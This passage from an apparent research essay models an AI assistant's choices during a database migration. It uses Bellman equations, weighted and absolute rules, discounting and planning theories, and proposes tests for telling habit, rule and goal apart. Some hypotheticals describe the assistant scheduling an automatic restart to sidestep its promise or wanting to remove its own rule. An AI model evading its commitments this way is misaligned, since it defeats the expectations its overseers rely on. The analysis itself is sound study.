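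Suppose again that the restart is certain to succeed, but that the assistant can also ask its colleague to release it from the promise. Asking takes time, so its continuation value is 7, and it is slightly awkward, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. With a penalty of 2 for breaking the promise, restarting gives 6, asking gives 6.5 and waiting gives 4, so the assistant asks. A model that contains only the project wrongly predicts a restart, and a model that contains only the rule wrongly predicts waiting. Without the option to ask, the far goal would settle the decision, but with it the modeller needs both the project and the rule. The modeller could have seen this by checking the conditions, since the lead in continuation value is 1, less than the near-term spread of 2, and the lead in near-term payoff is 0.5, less than the continuation spread of 4.

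### What coherence requires inside a free period

Some far-goal periods are especially simple. In a *free period*, no near-term payoff arises at all. If such a period runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the Bellman equation loses its payoff term:

$$V(s,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',t+1),\qquad t_0\le t<t_1.$$

This is the equation behind Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, except that it allows for chance and starts from the values $V(s,t_1)$ of leaving the period in each state. Those exit values may reflect anything that happens later, including penalties, promises and the deadline. The theorem's proof, once repaired to allow for longer circles, doesn't depend on where the final values come from. So when nothing happens by chance, the theorem applies to the period alone, with the exit states in place of the final states. In that case, the agent's choices in the period are optimal for some exit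 values that aren't all equal, unless those choices force all the exit states to have the same value.

A free period is a stretch of Wentworth's "empty space". Richard Ngo turned this idea into a procedure in another exchange with Wentworth. He suggested drawing a boundary around a reward-free section of a decision process, treating the states just outside it as terminal, and evaluating the agent's consistency within it. In the migration, the first two weeks might be such a section, since no promise is outstanding. The terminal states would then be the possible conditions of the project on Monday of the third week, described by details such as the tables moved and the money left.

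Ngo also proposed three checks for sections that the agent can leave at different times. The first is whether the agent takes the shortest path to the exit it chooses. The second is whether, for each pair of exits, it always prefers one unless the other is at least some fixed number of steps nearer. The third is whether these preferences rank all the exits. He added that a coherent agent can use many exits from different starting points if the exits are nearly equally good.

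Discounting makes these checks precise. Suppose exit A is worth 10, exit B is worth 8, and the agent multiplies value by 0.9 for each day of delay. Relative to B's 8, A is worth 9 if it is one day further away than B, 8.1 if it is two days further, and about 7.3 if it is three. So wherever the agent starts, it goes to A unless B is at least three days nearer. If it chose B when B was one day nearer, but elsewhere chose A when B was five days nearer, no pair of exit values could explain both choices at that discount rate.

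Few real periods are completely free of near-term payoffs. Suppose all such payoffs in a period lie within a range of width $\delta$, and the agent chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time. Without payoffs, A and B would have to tie, but here their values can differ by up to $\delta$. Each later decision before the exit can add up to another $\delta$ to the difference, so with $n$ decisions left after this one, the exit states can differ in value by as much as $(n+1)\delta$. The theorem therefore weakens steadily as the period gets longer. With a range of 0.1, ten decisions including this one allow a difference of 1.

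If the lead in continuation value exceeds the near-term spread at every state in the period, the agent always moves to the next state with the higher continuation value. It therefore can't choose A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step. A single such reversal shows that continuation value didn't decide both choices, provided the modeller has described the states properly.

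The modeller also needs to know how accurate the exit values must be. In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013) study a similar problem in planning. They divide a decision process into regions, such as the rooms of a maze, estimate a value for each exit, and solve each region separately. They note that where no reward can arise inside a region, only the relative values of the exits matter. In a period of fixed length, adding 100 to every exit value changes nothing. But if the agent discounts and can choose when to leave, the modeller must get the ratios between exit values right. If two exits are worth 110 and 108, being a day nearer to the second can be enough to make the agent choose it.

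Small errors do limited damage. If every estimate in a fixed-length free period is within $\epsilon$ of the true exit value, the values computed backwards from them are also within $\epsilon$, because neither averaging nor taking a maximum enlarges the error. The modeller therefore predicts the right action whenever its true lead exceeds $2\epsilon$. Hauskrecht and colleagues bound what an agent loses by planning region by region with such estimates. The loss is at most

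$$\frac{2\epsilon\beta^{\tau}}{1-\beta^{\tau}},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor per step and $\tau$ the least time that the agent spends in any region. With $\beta=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 1.8 if a region may last a single step, and about 0.11 if each lasts at least ten. Their experiments used much cruder estimates, giving one exit of a room a high value and the rest low ones to generate a policy for each way out. In a maze of 121 cells and eleven rooms, with 25 randomly chosen goals, the average expected cost was 10.72, against 9.96 for planning over the whole maze.

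Passing the test in every free period doesn't show that the same goal governs them all, because the test allows any exit values. To claim a single far goal, the modeller has to derive the exit values for all the periods from one utility function $U$, working backwards through everything between the periods.

### Absolute and weighted rules

The rules with penalties of 10 and 2 are *weighted* rules. Researchers who infer rules from behaviour call them soft constraints. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), each soft constraint has a real-valued penalty, and the agent tries to keep the sum of penalties low. An agent breaks a weighted rule if doing so helps the far goal enough. With a penalty of 10, the assistant would break its promise for a project worth more than 20.

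An *absolute* rule never gives way, so no single penalty can represent it for all projects. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain that such a rule violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. For example, the best outcome might be finishing on time with the promise kept (worth 8), the middle finishing late with the promise kept (worth 0), and the worst finishing on time with the promise broken. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 10, the worst outcome is worth −2, and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best and an 80% chance of the worst is exactly as good as finishing late. Under an absolute rule, a gamble is worse than finishing late if it carries any chance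 of a broken promise and better if it carries none, so no gamble is exactly as good.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers, which it compares entry by entry, as a dictionary orders words. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough for a single forbidden outcome. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding that outcome, and compares expected utility only if those probabilities are equal, so the far goal decides only between actions that tie on the first entry. They also prove that, under suitable discounting, such an agent has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so the modeller can still work backwards step by step.

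How often actions tie depends on what the rule is about. Suppose it forbids restarting the server before Friday. Every other action complies completely, so they all tie, and the far goal decides between them. Now suppose the rule requires the server to stay up. Copying tables has a 0.1% chance of crashing the server, and writing documentation has a 0.01% chance. The assistant would write documentation until Friday, however urgent the copying was. Nearly everything an agent does changes some risk slightly, so an absolute rule about outcomes could leave almost no far-goal periods. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases without trade-offs, which may be less common in practice.

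A weighted rule can produce the same behaviour as an absolute one when the stakes have a limit. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) preserves a strict order of priorities within a single total by subtracting a constant guaranteed to exceed everything else the agent could collect. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for systems without randomness where failure, once unavoidable, arrives within a bounded time. In these systems, some finite penalty for failure is always enough. Above that penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can and does as well at its task as any safe controller could, and larger penalties change nothing. In the promise example, penalties of 5 and 5,000 produce the same behaviour.

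A weighted rule needs a larger penalty to imitate an absolute one when the outcome is uncertain. A penalty that always stops the assistant from doing what it is sure would break a promise can be too small to stop it from risking breaking one. If copying tables is worth 1 more to the project than writing documentation, but raises the risk of a crash by 0.09 percentage points, the assistant will choose documentation only when the penalty for a crash is more than about 1,100. With a penalty of 10, it copies the tables.

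Some rules allow a certain amount of failure, such as at most one broken promise in ten. No fixed penalty represents these rules properly. In the original promise example, an assistant with this limit would do best to restart the server with a probability of exactly 10%. But a penalty below 4 would make it restart every time, and a penalty above 4 would make it wait every time. At exactly 4, any probability would be optimal, including those far over the limit. Massiani and colleagues give a two-action example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are ill suited to such tasks. So if a system breaks a rule at a steady low rate in identical situations, adjusting the penalty wouldn't explain that rate.

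### Discounting shrinks far-goal periods

An agent that discounts the future gives distant results less weight, while a near-term payoff keeps its full weight. If the far goal's lead will be worth $g$ when the result arrives in $n$ days, and the agent discounts by a factor $\gamma$ per day, the lead today is only $\gamma^n g$. The far goal is sure to decide only while $\gamma^n g>\Delta r$, or

$$n<\frac{\ln(g/\Delta r)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

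In the promise example with a penalty of 2, the far goal's lead is 4. At a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the assistant breaks the promise only if the result is at most six days away. At 0.99 per day, the limit is 68 days. At 0.9, doubling the value of the project adds fewer than seven days to the limit.

Near-term preferences could determine what this assistant does for most of a six-week project. On the first day, 42 days before the result, a lead of 4 is worth about 0.05, so a slight distaste for a tool could decide which tool it uses. Someone who tested the assistant on three-day tasks might find that it maximises very well, yet be quite wrong about how it starts a long task.

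Discounting protects a rule only if the penalty falls on the act itself. If the assistant minds only its colleague's anger, which comes 20 days later, it discounts that too, and the anger must be about eight times as bad as an immediate penalty to have the same effect on Wednesday's choice. Massiani and colleagues find the same pattern when the penalty falls on the eventual failure. The minimum penalty needed grows exponentially with the delay before failure, relative to the agent's time horizon, and can become extremely large if the agent is short-sighted.

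### Near-term payoffs later in the run

The continuation value counts everything later, including the near-term payoffs of later steps, so an action can have the higher continuation value for reasons unrelated to the far goal. Suppose the assistant must choose between two copying tools. The faster one would improve the project's expected result by 1, but would require a daily status report for 20 days. The assistant dislikes sending these reports, and each one lowers its payoff by 0.2. Together they subtract 4, so the slower tool leads by 3 in continuation value. Neither tool has any payoff on the day of the choice, so the condition $\Delta r<g$ holds easily. Yet a modeller who knows only the far goal will wrongly predict that the assistant chooses the faster tool.

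A stricter condition excludes such cases. Let $F(a)$ be the best expected final utility that the agent could reach after action $a$ if it cared about nothing else. Let $D$ be the sum of the ranges of possible near-term payoffs at this decision and all later ones. Any two courses of action can differ by at most $D$ in total near-term payoff. So if one action's $F$ exceeds every other action's by more than $D$, the agent takes that action because of the far goal. This condition is demanding, especially early in a long run, when the most payoffs are still to come. With 30 decisions left and a range of 0.1 at each, the gap in $F$ must exceed 3.

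A far goal can also decide the action when near-term payoffs are large. Suppose the assistant gains 5 whenever it starts the server and loses 5 whenever it stops it, and the server is always running at the end. Every loss from stopping the server is then cancelled by a later gain from restarting it. If stopping for maintenance would harm the project by 1, the continuation value of stopping is 4 higher than that of leaving the server on, because the assistant later regains 5 but the project loses 1. Leaving the server on has a near-term lead of 5, so the second condition attributes the choice to near-term preferences. But the assistant would stop the server if maintenance helped the project by 1, so the far goal is deciding the action.

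*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that an extra payoff leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it equals the change in some function of the state, called a potential, as the agent moves from one state to the next. The paper also shows that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the payoffs preserves the optimal policy in every environment. The modeller should therefore remove payoffs of this kind before comparing leads and spreads. In a run of fixed length, the potential must also be the same in every final state, or it becomes part of the far goal.

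### Rules that leave no trace

During the first two weeks, the assistant would have behaved the same way whether its penalty for breaking promises was 10, 2 or zero. A rule that forbids nothing the agent wants to do doesn't affect its behaviour, so a record of a far-goal period can't show that the agent lacks such a rule.

This limits what anyone can infer from records alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods for inferring constraints therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Such a method would miss the assistant's rule about promises if it had only the first two weeks of records.

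When a rule decides the action, it also hides how much the agent values the far goal. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, in which the agent may take the second at most three quarters of the time and takes it that often. Raising the reward for that action by any amount wouldn't change the agent's best behaviour, so we can't infer the size of the reward from the behaviour. Likewise, an assistant that waits until Friday because of an absolute rule would wait whether its project was worth 8 or 8,000. We can therefore learn little from its near-term periods about how hard it would work for the project in its far-goal periods.

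We can estimate the weight an assistant gives a rule only from choices near the point where it would start to break the rule. Suppose that breaking a promise would raise a project's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and that the assistant keeps its promise when the project is worth 18 but breaks it when the project is worth 22. The penalty it places on breaking a promise must then be between 9 and 11. If it keeps the promise in both cases, either the penalty is more than 11 or the rule is absolute, and we could distinguish the two only by testing a project with more at stake. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accepts a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. It would therefore reject a ban on breaking promises because the assistant broke one, although a penalty of 10 explains both choices.

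## Work out how the agent plans around rules that will bind it later

A rule can change what an agent does before the rule takes effect, if the agent expects it. On Monday of the third week, the assistant has not yet promised anything. Its colleague offers to help with the migration if the assistant promises to keep the server up until Friday. Suppose the help adds 1 to the project's expected worth whatever happens later, and the assistant already knows it will want to restart the server on Wednesday. As before, the project is worth 8 with the restart and 4 without it, and the penalty for breaking a promise is 10, so the assistant will keep the server up if it has promised to.

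| Monday | Wednesday | Worth to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Restart | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Decline | Restart | 8 |
| Promise | Wait | 1 + 4 = 5 |

An assistant that knows it keeps its promises can rule out the 9, which it could get only by promising not to restart the server and then restarting it. It declines, because declining yields 8 and keeping the promise would yield 5. If the assistant instead expects to restart the server anyway, it accepts because it expects 9. On Wednesday it keeps the promise, so the project gets 5 when it could have had 8 if the assistant had declined.

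A modeller who treats Monday as a self-contained period makes the same mistake. Monday has no near-term payoff, so only the exit values matter. If the modeller assumes that the assistant will always do what is best for the project, both exits are worth 8, the help makes promising look better, and the model wrongly predicts a promise. The correct exit value with a promise outstanding is 4.

To get the exit values right, the modeller works backwards and lets the rule choose whenever the rule will in fact decide. Let $\rho(s,t)$ be the action that a rule or habit will produce in state $s$ at time $t$, and let $W$ be the expected worth to the far goal. Leaving aside small near-term payoffs,

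$$W(s,t)=\begin{cases}\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s',t+1)&\text{when the far goal decides,}\\[4pt]\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\rho(s,t))\,W(s',t+1)&\text{when a rule or habit decides,}\end{cases}$$

with $W(s,T)=U(s)$. The second line has no maximum, because the agent isn't choosing for the sake of the goal at that point. The same method covers habits. If the assistant rechecks every table it has moved whenever it sees a warning, and knows this about itself, it has a reason to run the jobs that cause warnings early, while there are few tables to recheck.

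### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Economists came to this problem by studying saving and spending. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who plans their consumption for years ahead and gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is. If the person is free to reconsider the plan later, they generally won't follow it, even if nothing unexpected happens. They are certain to follow it only if they discount the future at a constant rate, because only then do they weigh 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as they do in 1957.

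Suppose an assistant divides the value of a result $n$ days away by $1+n$. A quick repair would give a result worth 5 on day 10, and a thorough one would give a result worth 8 on day 12. On day 0 the assistant values the quick repair at 5/11, or about 0.45, and the thorough one at 8/13, or about 0.62, so it plans the thorough repair. On day 10 it values them at 5 and about 2.7, so it does the quick one instead. An assistant that multiplies value by 0.9 for each day of delay would prefer the thorough repair throughout. It would value the thorough repair at 6.48 and the quick one at 5 on day 10, and the ratio would be the same on every earlier day.

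Strotz uses the term "spendthrift" for a person who never notices this conflict. People who do notice it can precommit, by removing options or arranging a penalty for their future selves. If they cannot precommit, they can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz calls consistent planning.

Later writers gave these responses their usual names. Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, discussed a person considering an addictive drug, an example that Hey and Lotito (2007) retell in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* The person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer to carry on. A *naive* agent (Hammond's word is "myopic") chooses whatever looks best at each moment, so it starts, intending to stop, and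 becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out, so it never starts.

McClennen (1990) defends another answer in *Connections*, a chapter of his book on dynamic choice. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it, even if it later prefers to do something else. In Hammond's example, it takes the drug and stops on schedule.

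The promise example has the same structure as the drug example. Promising and then restarting corresponds to taking the drug and stopping, declining corresponds to never starting, and promising and then waiting corresponds to addiction. The naive assistant ends with 5, the sophisticated one with 8 and the resolute one with 9. Here the resolute assistant sticks to a plan to break its promise, so it would behave as if it had no rule about promises.

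A system may not be sophisticated even if it would benefit from being so. Hey and Lotito tested 50 students at the University of York with gambles. Some people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. In one of the problems, such a person can take either a gamble slightly better than a 25% chance of £30, or a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. A naive person goes for the second choice, planning to try for the £50, but takes the £30 if they reach it. Overall, this gives them a 25% chance of £30, which is worse than the gamble they turned down. From choices and bids across twelve such problems, Hey and Lotito concluded that most of the students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated. The result concerns students and gambles, and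 people's answers in experiments like this are noisy, but it is still a reason to check for foresight before building it into a model.

The three kinds of agent behave differently only if the agent acts on different preferences on Monday and Wednesday. As Hey and Lotito note, someone who maximises expected utility throughout never faces the problem. If the assistant already counts the penalty of 10 on Monday, promising and restarting is worth 9 − 10 = −1 to it, so it declines, whichever of the three kinds of agent it is.

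So the modeller has to find out whether the assistant, when deciding on Monday, counts the penalty for breaking its promise on Wednesday. With a penalty of 10, a sophisticated assistant declines to promise either way. With a penalty of only 2, it would break the promise when the time came. If it counts that penalty on Monday, promising is worth 1 + 8 − 2 = 7 and declining is worth 8, so it declines. If it considers only the project on Monday, promising is worth 1 + 8 = 9, so it promises and then restarts the server on Wednesday.

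Precommitment shows the same difference. An assistant that on Monday thinks only of the project could schedule an automatic restart for Wednesday and then make the promise, provided its rule covers only what it does after promising. It would get the 9 without breaking the rule. An assistant that minds broken promises at all times would gain nothing by doing this. The first assistant might also want to remove the rule, which affects whether the division between periods will last.

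### What the earlier choice reveals

An observer can see the rule in one period and the far goal in the period before it. On Wednesday, the observer sees the assistant leave the server running although a restart would help. On Monday, the observer can see how much help the assistant demands before it promises to leave the server running. A sophisticated assistant that expects the promise to set the project back by 4 will accept help worth 5 and refuse help worth 3. A naive assistant will make the promise in return for any help.

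An observer can also learn how strongly the far goal matters to the assistant from what it asks for on Monday, before the rule applies. Its behaviour on Wednesday doesn't reveal this, because under an absolute rule it waits whatever the project is worth. But if waiting always halves the project's chance of success, a sophisticated assistant will want help worth more than 4 on Monday when the project is worth 8, and more than 4,000 when it is worth 8,000.

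A single promise doesn't show whether the assistant that made it is naive or sophisticated. In the original story, the assistant discovered only on Wednesday that a restart would help. Suppose that on Monday it put the chance of this at 20%, and that the promise loses nothing otherwise. The expected loss from promising is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 that the help is worth, so a sophisticated assistant promises. If a restart does turn out to help, the project gets 5 instead of 8, and the record looks the same as a naive assistant's. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see several Mondays with different levels of risk. With help worth 1, a sophisticated assistant stops promising once the risk passes 25%, while a naive one keeps promising.

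Instead of refusing to make a promise, a sophisticated assistant might offer to keep the server up "unless a restart turns out to save more than a day". If its colleague gives help worth 0.5 for this weaker promise, the project gets 8.5, which is better than declining. The rule has changed the wording of the promise, so someone who looked only for broken or refused promises would miss its influence.

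The rule can also serve the far goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who keeps failing to save for retirement but hates breaking promises. She can promise a concerned friend that she will save a fixed share of her salary. Similarly, an assistant that tends to neglect documentation could promise its manager a page every Friday. The rule would decide what the assistant does each Friday, but the assistant would have adopted it for the sake of the project. Strotz wondered why people don't do this more often, and suggested that uncertainty makes them want to keep their options open. The same applies to the assistant, since a promise about the server has little downside only while a restart looks unlikely to help.

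An agent with no rule may even behave as if it were obeying one. Suppose an assistant cares only about the project, and its colleague can read its plans and will help only if it intends to keep the promise. The help is now worth 5. Promising and waiting would give a total of 9, and declining would give 8. But once the help has arrived, restarting the server would bring the total to 13. An assistant that chooses afresh on Wednesday would restart the server. Its colleague can foresee this and won't help, so the assistant ends with 8. A resolute assistant plans to wait, gets the help and does wait, for a total of 9.

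Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia article also discusses, illustrates this problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you can foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns and acts on the result, even when that particular act does not serve them best. On their view, someone who was right to adopt the plan should drink, which many people find absurd.

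McClennen (1993) makes a similar point about shared rules in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. The standard theory of rational choice treats any rule as a maxim, to be followed only when following it helps. McClennen argues that people who think this way get less than they could by treating the rules as real constraints. If he is right, systems that pursue distant goals well may come to have something like rules for that reason alone. To predict what a system will do, the modeller needs to know only whether it does things like drinking the toxin or keeping the promise, not whether doing them is rational.

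### Rationality at a time and across time

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's attitudes on Monday and Wednesday must be consistent with each other. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend *time-slice rationality*, the view that all requirements of rationality concern how an agent is at one time. In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden holds that, for rational evaluation, your earlier and later selves are related in the same way as two different people. Lenman's critical review of the book, *Reasons without Humans*, quotes its two central claims. "Synchronicity" says that every rational requirement applies at a time, and "Impartiality" says that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

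The view covers beliefs as well as choices. Under the familiar principle of conditionalisation, people should update their old degrees of belief as new evidence comes in. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), Hedden replaces this principle with a norm about what to believe given the evidence one has now. On this view, if the assistant's notes from Monday turn out to be mistaken, it has no duty to build on what it used to think.

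Time-slice rationality leads to sophisticated planning in the promise case. On Monday, the assistant should predict its Wednesday self as it would predict a colleague who always keeps promises. If it has good evidence that it will wait, it should decline. The naive assistant's mistake is then a bad prediction on Monday. Time-slice rationality doesn't also require its two choices to fit together, so a run that ends with 5 can consist of choices that were each rational given what the assistant believed at the time.

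The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that plans do more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that rationality favours sticking to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and that planners should consider how they will see things at the end. Suppose the assistant can use either of two copying tools. One is safer and the other leaves clearer records, so neither is better overall, but they are not exactly equal either. The assistant picks the safer tool, spends a week setting it up, and then switches. Each choice may have been reasonable when it was made, but switching wasted a week. On Bratman's view, the assistant had a reason to carry on simply because it had settled on a plan. Time-slice rationality has no such requirement, although the assistant's present evidence about the cost of switching could still make carrying on the better choice.

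Others take a position between these views. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of one's incomplete plans. An assistant that plans to move the records by the deadline but never decides how violates this requirement. Podgorski (2016) defends requirements across time while accepting that Hedden's Impartiality is well motivated. A defender of time-slices could reply that any such requirements on reasoning derive from more basic ones about each moment.

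Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, two critics of planning theories, doubt that a prior plan is what matters. In their example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent them from finishing the memo, but enough seconds will. They only have to stop in time, whether or not they planned when. The behaviour of an agent like this is hard to divide into periods. The distant goal makes almost no difference to any one second, so a slight taste for browsing could decide what the agent does in each, yet the goal explains why the memo gets finished. The modeller can predict that the agent will finish without being able to predict when it will stop browsing.

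On Bratman's view, rationality applies to the run as a whole, so an agent can fail by abandoning a good plan for no reason, even if each step made sense in isolation. On Hedden's view, a run is more like the work of a succession of people. It may be orderly, but rationality does not require it to be.

The modeller can't tell from either verdict whether the run is coherent in the sense used here, because that depends on which outcomes the modeller has chosen. For example, an assistant might promise to wait in return for help worth 5, and then keep its promise. If the outcomes are just the project's results, no single utility function that assigns higher utility to better results fits both its choices, because on Wednesday it gave up 13 for 9. If the outcomes also include whether it kept its promise, one function fits both. So whether or not Hedden is right, the assistant is coherent about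 the project alone on Monday, and about the project and its promises together throughout.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that rational agents need not be consistent over time, but notes that time-slice rationality is a normative standard. This caveat matters here because the vocabulary is similar. A time-slice is a moment in the life of any agent, while a far-goal period may last two weeks and exists only if the far goal determines the agent's actions. Someone who thinks agents don't have to be consistent can still expect a particular assistant to be, perhaps because its developers trained it to finish long projects, and a reader who agrees with Bratman may find that an assistant drops its plans every few hours.

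Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, argues from psychology that the demand for coherence applies only within a single decision problem. In one experiment on imaginary job offers, most students chose $36,500 with 5 days' holiday over $31,500 with 15. But when the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the $31,500 one, most named a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference. Kim reasons that people construct many of their preferences for the problem at hand, and that nobody could consider every possible state and consequence at once.

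This is closer to the part-time model than time-slice rationality is, since it allows an agent to be coherent in one setting and have different preferences in the next. It also shows that an agent's preferences need not change only from one period to another. If an assistant ranks two tools one way when asked to choose between them and the other way when asked to price them, dividing its behaviour by time won't separate the two rankings.

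### A change of behaviour need not be a change of goal

On Monday of the third week, the assistant bargains hard over every hour of its colleague's time. From Wednesday to Friday it leaves the server alone, although a restart would bring the deadline within reach. Both behaviours follow from a single plan, in which the assistant promised not to restart the server in exchange for help worth 5 to the project, knowing that keeping the promise would set the project back by 4. An observer who had only that week's log would probably conclude instead that the assistant cared about speed on Monday and about its colleague's convenience by Wednesday.

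Anyone who interprets the assistant's behaviour this week as a change of goal will mispredict what it does next week. They will expect it to keep putting its colleague first on Monday, when no promise is outstanding, but it will restart the server at nine o'clock. They may also take the waiting as evidence that the system isn't a maximiser on Monday, although Monday's bargaining was far-sighted because it allowed for the waiting.

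The modeller can test which reading is right by changing how much the rule will set the project back later and checking whether the assistant's earlier choice changes. If waiting would set the project back by only 2, an assistant with one plan should promise in return for help worth 3, which it would have refused when the setback was 4. An assistant whose goal switches on Wednesday, and which doesn't foresee the switch, would promise in return for any help in both cases.

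This doesn't quite settle the matter, because an agent can also foresee a real change in its own preferences, as Strotz's consistent planner does. It is better evidence of a real change if the agent gives something up to restrict itself. Strotz points out that someone who discounts at a constant rate never wants to precommit, since their later selves will want to follow the plan anyway. If the assistant asks an administrator on Monday to block it from restarting the server until Friday, and nobody else is affected or watching, then it probably expects to want something on Wednesday that it doesn't want now. If its colleague is watching, the request may just be meant to make the promise believable and get the help.

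A single fixed utility function can sometimes predict everything an agent does even though its preferences change. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes to follow the same plan, and for one unchanging utility function to represent that plan. They call such plans "effectively consistent". Strotz argued more broadly that a consistent planner will act like someone with a constant discount rate, but his derivation fixes how much the person consumes in each short interval and works out only the best timing within it.

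An effectively consistent system can be predicted as if it had one goal, as long as it stays in the conditions under which it acts consistently. A new option, such as the chance to bind itself in advance, can make it behave differently from a system whose preferences never change. It might give something up to get that option, which the other system would ignore.

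## Test whether a period is run by habit, by a rule or by planning

Suppose the assistant has seen eleven warnings from its copying tool in the first four weeks, and each time it has rechecked every table it had moved. The rechecking may be a habit triggered by the warning, it may follow a rule against leaving a known fault unexamined, or it may be part of a plan to keep damaged records from spoiling the migration. The log fits all three explanations, and so would a longer log collected under the same conditions. To tell them apart, the modeller has to change a condition in a way that leads the explanations to different predictions.

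The modeller can start many copies of the assistant from the same saved state and change one fact in half of them. If the halves then differ in behaviour by more than chance would explain, the changed fact caused the difference.

### Four changes and what they should do

The modeller can first remove the value of the far outcome by having the company tell the assistant that it will throw the new database away, while the warnings keep appearing as before. A second test keeps the migration valuable but removes the cue, so that an ordinary email reports the same fault and the tool shows no warning. A third test switches off the checking tool, so that the assistant would have to look for damage in some other way, such as counting rows. A fourth makes each recheck delay the project longer.

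| Change | Habit | Rule | Planning for the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database has no future, warnings continue | Rechecks | Rechecks | Stops |
| Email reports the fault, no warning | Doesn't recheck | Rechecks | Rechecks |
| Checking tool is off | Tries the tool anyway, or carries on copying | Finds another check, or stops work | Finds another check if it is worth the time |
| Rechecks cost more and more | Keeps rechecking | Weighted rule gives way late, absolute rule never | Stops once a recheck costs more than it saves |

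If the results are clean, the first two changes are enough to separate the three explanations. The other two show how flexible the planning is or how strong the rule is.

The modeller should write down the rule's wording before the test. A rule against leaving faults unexamined "in records that somebody will use" stops applying when the company abandons the database, so an assistant following that rule would look like a planner.

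Raising the stakes measures the weight of a rule most directly after the company has abandoned the database. Suppose a recheck saves the project 1 unit on average, and the assistant places a penalty of 2 units on leaving a fault unexamined. While the project is live, the assistant rechecks until the loss from doing so passes 3 units, and the modeller must know what a recheck is worth to the project to work out the penalty. After the project is abandoned, a recheck saves nothing. If rechecking then delays another job the assistant still cares about, the assistant stops when the loss passes 2 units, which is the penalty itself.

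The assistant may also be planning for a nearer goal than the one in the model. If a manager praises it every Friday for a clean report, it may recheck to earn that praise. The modeller should therefore abandon the database but leave the Friday reports unchanged. If the assistant still rechecks, it may be planning only a few days ahead.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

*Outcome devaluation*, a standard test in animal psychology, changes the value of an outcome while keeping the cues the same. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because past rewards have strengthened the response. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others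 an aversion to the free food, by pairing the food with an injection that made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. This happened both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session.

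The lever delivered no food during this test. If pressing had produced pellets that the rats now disliked, they could have learned on the spot to press less, and the experiment would no longer have tested what they already knew. The control rats had also been ill, so illness alone couldn't explain the difference. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Both precautions also apply to the assistant. The modeller should look at how the assistant responds to the first warning after the announcement, before anyone has praised or criticised it for rechecking. The modeller should also tell some copies that the company has abandoned a different database, in case any bad news makes the assistant less thorough.

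Rats do not always pass this test. After extended training, they may keep pressing a lever for a pellet they would refuse to eat (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). Psychologists take this as the mark of a habit.

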